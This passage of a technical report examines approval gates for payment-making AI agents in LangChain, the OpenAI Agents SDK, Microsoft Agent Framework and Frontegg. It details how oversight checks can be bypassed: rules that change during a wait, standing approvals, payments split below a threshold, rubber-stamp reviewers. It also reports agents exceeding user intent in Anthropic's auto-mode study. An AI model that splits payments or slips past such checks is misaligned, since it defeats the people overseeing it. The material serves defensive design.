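    amount = request.tool_call["args"].get("amount")
    within_limit = isinstance(amount, (int, float)) and amount <= 5000
    return not within_limit

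approval = HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
    interrupt_on={
        "send_payment": {
            "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"],
            "when": needs_approval,
        },
    },
    interrupt_mode="per_call",
)
```

The rule holds every payment for a person's approval unless the amount is a number that is 5,000 or less. A payment is therefore also held if the model leaves out the amount or writes it as text. A more obvious version would treat a missing amount as zero and let the payment through without approval.

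Rules that check text are harder to get right. One of LangChain's example rules allows a database command if it begins with `SELECT`, the instruction for reading data. A command that begins with `SELECT` and continues with a deletion would also pass, and some databases would run both parts. Another rule allows file changes if the path begins with `/workspace/`, but `/workspace/../payroll` would also pass, and it leads outside that folder. Rules like these need to parse the whole command or resolve the full path.

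### When the rule's result changes

The middleware runs the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule now returns false, the tool runs and the person's answer has no effect, even if it was a rejection.

Suppose the $5,000 limit comes from a settings file. While the $7,200 payment waits for the deputy, somebody raises the limit to $10,000. The deputy rejects the payment, and the program resumes the agent with her answer. The rule now compares 7,200 with 10,000 and returns false, so the money goes to the changed account. Deploying new code with the higher limit would have the same effect.

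Sometimes a rule stops matching just because time has passed. A company might hold all payments to accounts that changed in the past month. If an account changed 29 days before the agent proposed a payment and the deputy takes three days to answer, the rule no longer matches when she does. AWS recommends judging risk by circumstances such as the time of day, which can also change during the wait.

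LangChain therefore requires a rule to return the same result for the same call. The rule above does this as long as nobody changes the number in the code while a payment is waiting. If a rule depends on facts that can change, the developer can evaluate it once, store the result under the call's identifier, and read the stored result when the agent resumes. It is also sensible to have the payment function check the company's own approval records and refuse any payment that someone has rejected.

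When the middleware handles several calls together, it reports an error if the result has changed for only some of them. A payment handled on its own doesn't have this protection, because it is the only call in its group, so any change affects the whole group.

### A refusal that looks like a success

Suppose a developer builds a screen with a text box and sends whatever the deputy types as a "respond" answer. She writes, "Don't pay this, the account number has changed." The payment function doesn't run, but the model receives her sentence as the result of a successful call, and software that counts successful calls would include it. The model may treat it as a refusal, or it may write to the supplier that the invoice has been paid.

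An approval can go wrong in the same way. If the manager types "Approved", the payment doesn't run, but the model receives a successful result. The agent may then treat the payment as sent while the supplier waits for the money.

The name "respond" has had more than one meaning. A note from the middleware's early development, shown on the code comparison tool SemanticDiff, proposes renaming `respond` to `reject`. LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, an older JavaScript reference page, lists only approve, edit and reject. CodSpeed's *feat(langchain): add `respond` decision to HITL middleware* records a later change that brought "respond" back as a separate decision. Code based on early examples may still use "respond" to mean a refusal.

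The simplest fix is to leave "respond" out of the allowed decisions, as in the rule above. Writing only `True` next to the tool's name allows all four decisions. In JavaScript, `true` didn't originally include "respond", but LangChain added it in the release that introduced per-call review, so an upgrade can add the option to an existing payment gate.

### One invalid answer, two payments

In per-call mode, each held call gets its own interrupt. Suppose the agent proposes three large payments in one turn, and the deputy approves two and edits the third, but her form leaves out the account number. The program sends all three answers together, and LangGraph reports the edit as invalid. By then the two approved payments may already have run, although they still appear as pending. If they have, the agent pays those two suppliers a second time when the deputy corrects the form and resubmits it.

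To help prevent this, each interrupt includes a response schema, a machine-readable description of the answers it accepts. The program can check every answer against its schema before sending any, or send the answers one at a time. If an answer sent alone is invalid, LangGraph saves nothing and reports which field is wrong, so the deputy can correct it.

The check covers only the form of an answer, so a wrong account number in the correct format passes. In Python, LangGraph also doesn't check edits for tools that define their arguments with a plain JSON schema, a common format for describing data. Other validation code attached to a tool runs only when the tool runs.

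A once-only payment key, an identifier that lets the bank refuse a repeated instruction, protects against the remaining duplicates. If the key is the tool call's identifier, the bank can refuse the duplicate when one call runs twice, but not when the model proposes the payment again after an edit, because the new call has a new identifier.

A key made from the supplier and invoice number covers that case too. It would also stop the second of two $3,600 payments for the same invoice, but not the first. The payment function therefore still needs to check for a rejection. If the company pays some invoices in instalments, each instalment needs its own key.

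### Batched and per-call review

The middleware's older mode, batched review, is still the default. It puts all the held calls from one model turn into a single interrupt.

| | Batched | Per-call |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts | One for all held calls in a turn | One for each held call |
| Matching answers to calls | By position in a list | By interrupt ID |
| Answering only some calls | Not possible | Possible; the others stay pending |
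| Edits | Can switch to a different tool | Must keep the same tool |
| Calls that don't need approval | Probably wait for the held ones | Run right away |

Matching by position is risky for payments. If the screen sorts requests by amount and returns the answers in that order, the program can apply an approval to the wrong supplier's payment. Batched review also makes routing harder, because the program must collect every decision before it resumes. If one request goes to the finance manager and another to the legal department, both wait for the slower answer.

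The sources disagree about what happens in batched mode to calls that don't need approval. The early development note says no tool can run until people have decided on all the held calls, which fits LangChain's description of the middleware pausing before any tool runs. The older JavaScript page says calls that don't need approval execute immediately. The first account seems more likely. If it is right, a $72 payment proposed together with the $7,200 one would also wait for the deputy.

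LangChain recommends per-call review for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. A program that answers with lists would then send answers in the wrong form, so the mode is worth setting explicitly. With per-call review, the developer has to list the approval middleware before any middleware that retries failed tools. Otherwise the deputy can get a second approval request for the same payment after a retry.

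The version numbers differ between the two programming languages:

| Feature | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Approval middleware | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| `when` rules | 1.3.3 | 1.4.6 |
| Per-call review | 1.4.6 | 1.5.18 |
| Labels on rejections and responses | 1.5.2 | 1.6.7 |

According to LangChain, version 1.4.6 added per-call review in Python and `when` rules in JavaScript, so a developer who reads the guide for the wrong language may rely on a feature their version lacks. LangChain's *Changelog* (2026) dates Python version 1.0 to 20 October 2025, 1.3.0 to 12 May 2026 and 1.4.0 to 1 September 2026. Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates 1.5.2 to 18 November. Since 1.4.6 came after 1.4.0, per-call review was at most 11 weeks old by then.

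Version 1.5.0 added another control in beta, an "auto mode" in which a model blocks tool calls it classifies as risky, according to LangChain. It blocks the call without asking a person, so it can't replace the finance manager's approval.

### Writing the pause by hand

Developers can also pause the program anywhere by calling LangGraph's `interrupt` function directly, as in UiPath's integration. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that when the program resumes, LangGraph restarts the whole node, the step that contains the pause, so any code in that node before the pause runs again.

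If the code before the pause emails the finance manager, she gets a second email after the decision. If it makes the payment, the supplier is paid before anyone has approved it and again after the decision, even if the payment was rejected. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node. In the forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer called this splitting "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer had found an internal flag that turns on when a node resumes, but it also turns on when LangGraph retries a failed node, so it can't be used to reliably distinguish a resume from a retry.

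There are two less visible traps:

- **Error handling.** LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, the signal a program normally uses for errors. Code that catches every exception also catches this one, and the run doesn't stop. If the next line makes the payment without checking for an approval, the money goes out.
- **Several pauses in one node.** LangGraph matches answers to pauses by their order. If a node asks about each invoice on a list and the list changes during the wait, an approval for one invoice can count for another.

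### What the options leave out

The Python middleware has four settings: the list of tools, a prefix for request descriptions, the note about edits, and the choice between batched and per-call review. For each tool, the developer can also set the allowed decisions, a description and a `when` rule. The middleware has no setting for an approver, a deadline, a deputy or a place to store audit records.

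One of LangChain's JavaScript examples gives a deletion the description "Requires manager approval", but this is only display text. The middleware doesn't look for a manager or check who answered. The standard approval is `{"type": "approve"}`, with no field for a name.

The developer therefore has to build four things:

- **Approver.** The program turns "finance manager" into a person, sends the request, and requires a login. Before it resumes the agent, it checks that this person may approve the payment.
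- **Deadline.** LangGraph waits indefinitely. A separate scheduled job has to look for requests that are more than a day old. LangGraph 1.2.0 added time limits for nodes, but they limit how long an attempt can run and don't appear to count the time spent waiting for a person.
- **Deputy.** The scheduled job closes the manager's request and opens one for the deputy. The program has to refuse answers to closed requests.
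- **Audit record.** The program writes each request and its outcome to a database that the agent can't change.

If neither person answers the request, the job can resume the agent with a rejection. The model then receives a message that begins "User rejected the tool call", although no user did. The audit record should mark the request as expired.

For the $7,200 invoice, the rule returns true and LangGraph saves the run. The program sends the request to the finance manager, and after a day the scheduled job passes it to the deputy. She compares the account numbers and rejects the payment. The program first records her name and reason, then resumes the agent with this answer:

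```python
agent.invoke(
    Command(resume={request_id: {
        "type": "reject",
        "message": "The account differs from the one on file. "
                   "Do not pay any part of this invoice.",
    }}),
    config={"configurable": {"thread_id": thread_id}},
)
```

The program saves the rejection to the database before resuming the agent, so it can send the rejection again after a crash and restart. If it resumed the agent first and then crashed, the decision could take effect without being recorded.

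LangChain's commercial platform, LangSmith, can save some of this work. Its Studio tool turns a response schema into a form, and LangChain's example has an approval switch, a note and an amount. The form doesn't specify who may fill it in or what happens if nobody answers within a day. A company that plans to use LangSmith's paid deployment service should check whether the service offers named approvers, deadlines and audit logs before building them itself.

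### Checkpoints and audit records

Checkpoints provide only a partial audit trail. They preserve the conversation, the proposed call and the result, which can help explain why the agent proposed the payment. But they are designed to let a run continue, and they leave out or obscure facts that an auditor needs.

The most important of these is the approver's identity. Because the standard answer doesn't include the approver's name, the checkpoint can show that someone rejected the payment but not that the deputy did. The program could add her name to the state, but the record would then depend on the same code that runs the agent.

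Approvals are also hard to find in the conversation. Recent versions label the messages that the middleware creates for "reject" and "respond", but not the tool's output after "approve" or "edit". A $7,200 payment that the manager approved can therefore look just like a $72 payment that needed no approval.

Edits can mislead an auditor too. The model's message still contains the call it proposed, but the bank received the edited one, so an auditor who reads only the proposed call would see the wrong account number. LangChain adds a note to the result listing the arguments used, but the developer can turn this note off.

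Finally, saved checkpoints may become unreadable if a company downgrades its software. Version 0.6.0 of Deep Agents, a LangChain package for building more complex agents, introduced a checkpoint format that earlier versions can't read. LangChain advises converting the affected threads with a recovery script or discarding them before the downgrade. Discarding a thread is unacceptable if it holds the only evidence of who approved a payment, though it may be acceptable for an unfinished chat.

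A separate audit record avoids these problems, but LangChain's sample code for one needs changes. The sample writes to the log only if the person approves, so the deputy's rejection would leave no entry. It also takes the user's identity from the saved state, which may name the clerk who started the run. For payments, the program should take the name from the reviewer's login and record every outcome. It should create the entry when it sends the request, using the tool call's identifier so that a restart updates the same entry instead of adding another. If the entry also includes the thread ID, an auditor can find the checkpoint for as long as it exists.

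## OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework: saving a paused run

The OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit) and the Microsoft Agent Framework are code libraries like LangChain, but they handle the wait differently. OpenAI's SDK gives the paused run to the developer's program, which can save it as text in a database and load it weeks later. Microsoft's framework ends the run with a request for approval, and the program starts a new run once it has the answer.

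### From the payment call to the list of interruptions

In OpenAI's SDK, a developer gates a tool with the `needsApproval` setting (`needs_approval` in Python). Setting it to true holds every call. The developer can instead supply a function that decides call by call. According to OpenAI's Python guide, this function receives the run's context, the arguments the model proposed and the call's identifier. To apply the company's policy, it would return true if the amount is over 5,000, missing or not a number.

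OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the guide for JavaScript, describes what happens next:

1. Before a tool runs, the SDK checks the tool's approval rule.
2. If the call needs approval and nobody has decided on it yet, the SDK records a request and doesn't run the tool.
3. At the end of the model's turn, the run pauses and returns all open requests in a list called `interruptions`. Each request includes the tool's name and arguments.
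4. The developer's program shows the requests to a person and calls `approve` or `reject` for each one.
5. The program passes the updated state back to the SDK, and the run continues.

The program can resume the run before it has all the answers. If the agent has proposed three large payments and the deputy has decided on two, those two calls go ahead or end as rejected, and the third pauses the run again.

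The SDK has no equivalent of LangChain's "edit". OpenAI's *RunState*, the reference page for a saved run, lists methods for approving and rejecting a call but none for changing its arguments. To correct an account number, the deputy has to reject the payment and explain why. The model then proposes a new call, which needs its own approval.

A threshold also works only if the amount is one of the tool call's arguments. An agent that pays through a bank's website with OpenAI's computer tool produces clicks and key presses, and a click's screen coordinates don't show that it will send $7,200. One approval can also cover a whole sequence of actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking. A payment function with a field for the amount is much easier to guard.

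### Requests from nested agents

One agent can call another as a tool. For example, a general office agent might call an invoice agent, which then calls `send_payment`. The approval request for the $7,200 payment appears in the list for the office agent's run, and the program resumes that run after the decision. The developer therefore has only one list to check, however many agents are involved.

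The developer can put a gate on the call to the invoice agent, on the payment, or on both. A manager who approves the call only lets the invoice agent start, possibly before it has read an invoice, so the payment tool needs its own gate. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly recommends placing automatic validation next to the tool that has the side effect, because input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer.

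OpenAI's release notes for version 0.4.4 of the JavaScript SDK list a fix for resuming nested runs, so a company on an older version should upgrade before relying on this feature.

### Would approving $50 release $7,200?

By default, an approval covers one call. If the program sets `alwaysApprove`, the approval covers every call to that tool for the rest of the run. According to the documentation, approving a $50 payment this way would also release the $7,200 one.

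For example, a manager might use `alwaysApprove` to approve a $50 payment through a tool that requires approval for every call. If the agent proposes a $7,200 payment later in the same run, the SDK determines that the call needs approval, but then finds the stored decision for that tool and runs the payment without asking anyone.

The format of the saved run points the same way. For each tool, OpenAI stores either a list of strings or a single true or false. The strings are presumably call identifiers, so the entries would look roughly like this, with the other fields left out:

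```text
Ordinary approval:   "send_payment": { "approved": ["call_1"] }
With alwaysApprove:  "send_payment": { "approved": true }
```

Neither entry has a field for an amount or an account, so the SDK can't limit the standing approval to small payments. A developer can confirm this in a few minutes by testing a payment function that only writes to a log.

If the tool requires approval only for payments over $5,000, the $50 payment doesn't produce a request, so nobody can attach a standing approval to it. But if a manager approves a $5,100 payment with `alwaysApprove`, the $7,200 payment would still go through without another approval, and so would a later payment of $70,000.

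The standing approval can also last a long time, because OpenAI treats a saved and resumed run as the same run and includes the approval in the saved text. If one run works through a month of invoices, an approval given on the first day still applies on the last. The reference page lists no method for withdrawing it, and because later calls don't pause, the manager gets no new request to reject. AWS's advice that standing approvals be narrow and revocable would rule out this kind of approval for payments. The simplest protection is to leave the standing approval option off the approval screen and start a new run for each invoice.

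### What the model receives after a rejection

When the deputy rejects a payment, the SDK sends the model a message in place of the tool's result. The program can use her reason as the message. Otherwise, the SDK sends the developer's general error message, if there is one, or its own default.

The run then continues, and the model can propose the payment again. An ordinary rejection applies only to one call, and a new attempt is a new call with its own identifier. A second attempt at $7,200 would therefore produce a second approval request, while two payments of $3,600 would each stay below the threshold and run without approval.

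The `alwaysReject` option blocks the tool for the rest of the run, which stops the smaller payments if every call needs approval. It probably doesn't stop them if only payments above a threshold need approval, because, according to the JavaScript guide, the SDK checks the approval rule first, and a $3,600 call doesn't need approval. The same order might let a rejected payment run if somebody raises the limit during the wait, as can happen in LangChain. OpenAI's guides don't make this clear, so the payment function needs the same check for rejections here.

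### A run stored as text

In JavaScript, `toString()` turns a paused run into text, and `RunState.fromString()` turns the text back into a run. No server has to keep running in between. For the $7,200 invoice, the program stores the text with the call's identifier. As with LangChain, a scheduled job passes the request from the manager to the deputy, and the program records the deputy's rejection before it resumes the run:

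```js
const state = await RunState.fromString(agent, savedText);
const request = state.getInterruptions()
  .find((item) => item.rawItem.callId === pendingCallId);

state.reject(request, {
  message: "The supplier's account number has changed. " +
           "Leave this invoice unpaid.",
});
const result = await run(agent, state);
```

The saved text contains the conversation, the proposed call, the decisions so far and the application's context, which is the data the program gave the run at the start. If that data includes a bank password, the password ends up in the database of pending approvals. OpenAI warns developers to keep secrets out of the context. The SDK leaves out the keys for its own tracing service by default, but it can't recognize the company's secrets.

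Context data can also go out of date. If the context holds the supplier's account number and someone corrects the supplier's file during the wait, the resumed run still has the old number. The developer can supply fresh data when loading the run. In JavaScript, the default method, `merge`, adds the saved approvals to the new data, while `replace` uses the new data as it is, which seems to discard the saved decisions. In Python, replacing the context on loading doesn't remove the old data from the stored text, so a password saved by mistake stays there until someone deletes it.

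The saved text can also be loaded more than once, so the program has to close the request before it resumes the run. Otherwise a double click could load the same run twice and pay twice. Access to the stored text matters, as it does for Salesforce's approval records, because someone who can edit the text might change the account number or add an approval. OpenAI's guides don't mention a signature that would reveal the change.

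### When the code changes during the wait

The saved text refers to agents by name but doesn't include their code. Whoever loads the run has to supply the agent, so the instructions, approval rule and payment function come from the version of the program running that day. If the developers release a new version while the manager is away for two weeks, a call proposed under the old version goes to the new version's payment function.

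This can change what an approval means. If the old function took amounts in dollars and the new one takes cents, a manager could approve $7,200 and the supplier would receive $72, because the stored amount is still 7200. If the units changed from cents to dollars instead, a stored call for $72, written as 7200, would become a payment of $7,200 and might not stop at the gate again.

An update to the SDK can change the run too. Version 0.10.0 of the JavaScript SDK changed the default model from gpt-4.1 to gpt-5.4-mini. A run paused before the update and resumed after it would presumably continue with the new model, unless the developer had specified a model. The saved text already contains the payment call, but a different model would decide how to respond to the deputy's rejection.

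OpenAI recommends that developers who expect long waits install two versions of the SDK side by side and write the code that chooses between them. Developers give their own program a version number, save it with each run, and load old runs with the version that created them. The Python guide similarly advises storing a version marker and sending each run to matching code. The saved text has its own version number, but that number identifies only the text's format. It doesn't track changes to the developer's code, such as a payment function switching to cents.

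Maintaining two versions takes work, and a deadline for approvals limits how long the company must maintain both. If every request closes within two days, the developers can remove the old version two days after it stops creating new runs. Without a deadline, one forgotten request could keep the old version in use for a year.

### Microsoft Agent Framework: the answer starts a new run

Microsoft Agent Framework is for developers who write agents in Python or .NET, and it is separate from Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains that when a function call needs approval, the run completes with an approval request instead of a final answer. The developer's program must then get the decision from a person and pass it back in a new run.

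| | OpenAI Agents SDK | Microsoft Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|
| While a person decides | The run is paused | The run has ended |
| After the decision | The same run continues | A new run continues the conversation |
| Answers | Approve or reject, with optional text for the model | Yes or no |
| Standing approval covers | Any call to the tool | Any call, or only identical calls |
| Standing approval lasts for | The run | The session |

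Python developers require approval for a tool by setting `approval_mode` to `always_require`. The default is `never_require`, so a payment tool without this setting makes payments without waiting for approval. In .NET, developers wrap the tool in a special type. Microsoft's .NET sample for web applications turns off a compiler warning that this type is for evaluation only, so a company should check the type's status before using it in production.

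After every run, the program has to check for new approval requests and repeat the process until none remain. Microsoft's Python tutorial has a loop for this, but it answers each request with `True`, so it approves everything unless the developer follows the comment to replace `True` with a person's input.

The loop has a second weakness when the program doesn't use a session, the object that stores the conversation. On each pass, the loop sends the model only the original question, the latest requests and the answers to them. If the agent pays one invoice and then proposes paying a second, the model's input on the next pass may not include the first payment, so the model could propose it again. With a session, the earlier payment should remain in the conversation.

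### Standing approvals and small amounts

Microsoft's post *Agent Harness* (29 June 2026) describes a harness, a ready-made set of agent functions, that adds standing approvals. In its example, a finance assistant places simulated trades, and the user can approve one trade, all future trades whatever their arguments, or only future trades whose arguments match exactly. The harness stores this choice in the session, so the choice survives a restart if the user exports the session beforehand and imports it afterward.

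For payments, the broad option has the same effect as OpenAI's `alwaysApprove`. The exact option wouldn't let a $50 approval release $7,200, but it would release a second $50 payment to the same account. That payment may be next month's fee or a duplicate payment of the same invoice. Including an invoice number in the arguments would distinguish the two cases. The sample screen offers both options for every held tool, so the developer of a payment agent needs a different screen.

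The harness also accepts rules that approve calls automatically. Microsoft's example approves trades with an estimated value below $1,000. Returning `true` from one of these rules releases the call, whereas in OpenAI's `needsApproval` it holds the call. A developer who copied the test "amount over 5,000" from `needsApproval` into one of Microsoft's rules would release the large payments and send the small ones to the manager.

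The harness checks the rules in order and releases the call as soon as one returns "true". If a rule returns "false", the call goes to the next rule or to a person. A company can't use one rule to release small payments and a second to stop payments to changed accounts, because the first would release a small payment to a changed account before the second was checked. Both conditions have to be in the same rule.

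### What both frameworks leave to the developer

Neither framework's approval answer includes the approver's name. OpenAI's `approve` takes the request and an option for standing approval. In the money transfer example in Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop with AG-UI*, a guide to connecting an agent to a web interface, the browser or other client sends back the request's identifier and a yes or no. Unless the program checks who is answering, the approver may be the same person who is talking to the agent, as with Copilot Studio's approval switch for individual tools.

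Another problem with the .NET version of the web example is that the server rebuilds the payment call from messages the client returns with the answer. An altered client could presumably send back a different account number with a genuine "yes". The server should keep the original call and take only the identifier and the decision from the client.

Both frameworks also leave routing to the program, including finding a deputy. Microsoft's web guide suggests a two-minute limit on the client's connection, which suits a user at the screen but not a manager on leave, and gives no next step if time runs out. OpenAI, by contrast, advises developers of cybersecurity agents to record decisions and their outcomes, and to block the action if the review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable. The same policy makes sense for payments, but the developer has to write it. OpenAI notes that applications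 built with its SDK don't inherit the automatic review in Codex, its coding agent.

The saved approvals in OpenAI's SDK have no field for the approver, the time of the decision or the amount, so, like LangChain's checkpoints, they make only a partial audit trail. On 14 May, Microsoft (2026) described a separate governance toolkit for Agent Framework that adds policy checks and an audit log. The log links its entries with hashes so that later changes can be detected. One of the examples, for loan processing, includes an approval gate.

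### Frontegg's approval flows

A company can also buy the missing parts. *Approval flows*, by the vendor Frontegg, describes a feature of its product Agen for Work, which controls which tools an agent may use. When a policy requires approval for a tool, the product pauses the action and sends a request to the people the company has chosen.

An administrator builds a chain of approval steps. Each step lists its approvers, as groups or individual email addresses, and sets a minimum number of approvals, so a large payment could need approval from one person in finance and then one in security. Requests go out by email or text message, and the product can send a reminder after, for example, 60 minutes. If the company hasn't set up a chain, the request still appears on a page of pending requests, but nobody receives a notification.

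The only timeout action in Frontegg's settings is automatic approval, which takes effect after 120 minutes in its example. The company describes this as useful where "silence implies consent", but advises leaving it off for high-risk actions. If it were on, the $7,200 would go to the changed account while the manager was on leave. Frontegg says that a flow defines "escalation behavior", but the settings don't include passing an unanswered request to a deputy. Putting the manager and the deputy in one group has the same drawback as Microsoft's "First to respond".

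The agent's calls to the payment tool also have to pass through the product. If the agent calls a payment function inside the company's own program, Frontegg presumably doesn't check the call against its policy. The developer would then have to connect the two systems so that a decision in Frontegg resumes the right saved run. Frontegg's webhook, which automatically sends a message to another program when a request's status changes, might work for this. Before relying on it, the company should test whether the message identifies the approver and the exact payment, and what its program does if the message arrives twice.

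## Evidence from use: approval rates, review load and an AWS outage

A company can set the threshold, routing and timeout correctly and still pay the changed account, because the deputy may click "Approve" without comparing the numbers. The data on how people answer approval requests comes mainly from programmers, who probably answer many more of them a day than a finance manager does.

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or prompts behind either figure, so the rise may only reflect a different sample. Anthropic also used the 97% figure to promote its own product, arguing that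 the default should be "auto mode", in which a model checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rate depends on what the agent proposes as well as on how carefully people read:

approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*

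Here *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *c* is the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects, and *f* is the share of good requests that the reviewer rejects. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97% of requests, but so does one who rejects 30 at random and catches about one bad request. If 100 of the 1,000 were bad, a reviewer who approved 97% would have missed at least 70 of them.

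Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people look harder at a plan than at a single command, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A programmer can reject a harmless plan because she prefers a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans.

A company can measure *c* by seeding the queue with test requests that contain a known fault, such as an invoice with a changed account, and counting how many the approvers reject. The payment function must block these test payments in case somebody approves one. A handful of tests gives little evidence, because a reviewer who catches three in four bad invoices still has about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten.

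Decision times can reveal some careless approvals. A deputy who approves an invoice four seconds after opening it is very unlikely to have compared two account numbers. A long decision time is weaker evidence of a careful check, since she may have left the form open over lunch. To measure decision times, the software has to record when she opened the request, which AWS's recommended log fields leave out.

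Later reversals, such as a payment the company tries to recall, show which approvals were wrong, but only when somebody noticed the error, and a supplier may take months to complain. A second person can find more errors by rechecking a random sample of approved payments.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

In a seeded-error experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

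| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The 137 and the 110 come from subtracting Anthropic's other figures. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Using the testers as a second check after auto mode would have added little, because they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

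These testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers on real projects may do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side stopped in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command. Its March publication partly fills that gap, reporting that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. Auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

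Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who clicked quickly may also have reached more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. A company can check for fatigue in its own approvers by placing test invoices at both the start and the end of a long queue.

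Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Auto mode's errors resemble a problem with standing approvals. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user said earlier for consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a $7,200 payment to a new account seems to need the same review.

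### Experienced users stop approving each step

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much freedom people give its agents. According to Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. According to the study as reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), these rates cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. The experienced group therefore consists of heavy users, who may have wanted more automation from the start.

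Anthropic also cautions that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the shift may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste once they knew the product.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual. Some of the increase may occur because users who no longer get approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to reject an action. Interrupting often works for code, but it is too late once a bank has accepted a payment.

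By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which comes close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Commands that run this way produce no prompt, so the 97% approval rate presumably excludes them. A company that reports its approval rate should also report how many actions ran under standing approvals.

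### More code than reviewers could read

Reviewers also have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes are merged into the shared code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

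Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI may not explain all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that person's output in earlier months and with coworkers' output in the same month, their main estimate was a factor of 1.46.

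Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Much of the checking moved to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
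| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. A silent approval can follow a careful reading or a quick click, and the company's data doesn't show which.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes also fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence that review still worked, because a lenient reviewer also merges most changes, and people revert a faulty change only after someone finds the fault. He et al. warn that both measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

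The study covers one company with no limit on its AI spending, and it didn't examine approvals of payments or other business actions. But the same calculation of review load applies to those approvals. If an agent triples the number of proposed actions and the company adds 50% more approvers, each approver gets twice as many requests, whether they concern code or invoices.

### How many approvals fit in a day

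Suppose a company's agent proposes 600 payments a day, and 120 of them exceed $5,000. A proper check, including the comparison of account numbers, takes six minutes. Three people can approve payments, and each has two hours a day for it. Together they have

3 × 120 minutes ÷ 6 minutes = 60 reviews a day.

Half the requests go unanswered. After five working days, the backlog is 300 payments, which would take the three reviewers another five days to clear if no new requests came in. They could keep up by spending three minutes on each payment, but the account numbers might be the first thing they stopped checking.

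A timeout doesn't help here because it passes the manager's unanswered requests to a deputy whose own queue is already full. The final fallback then either blocks the requests, so 60 suppliers a day don't get paid on time, or approves them, so 60 large payments a day go out without review.

The company might raise the threshold to $10,000, which in this example leaves 50 requests a day. The approvers can manage that many, but the 70 daily payments between the old and new thresholds, including the $7,200 invoice, would go through without review. At an average of $7,000 each, they total $490,000 a day. A better rule would hold every payment over $10,000 and any smaller payment to a changed account. If six smaller payments a day go to changed accounts, the rule would hold 56 payments a day, including the invoice.

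| Payments held | Requests a day | Minutes needed | Unanswered, three approvers | Unanswered, two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $5,000 | 120 | 720 | 60 | 80 |
| Over $10,000 | 50 | 300 | 0 | 10 |
| Over $10,000, or to a changed account | 56 | 336 | 0 | 16 |

The last column shows what happens when the manager goes on leave. Two approvers can do 40 reviews a day, so even the better rule leaves 16 requests unreviewed. The company needs a third approver for those weeks or must accept late payments. It should also watch for approvals getting faster as the queue grows, because approvers may have stopped questioning what the system gives them. The EU's rule on over-reliance, discussed in the next section, addresses this problem.

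### The AWS outage of December 2025

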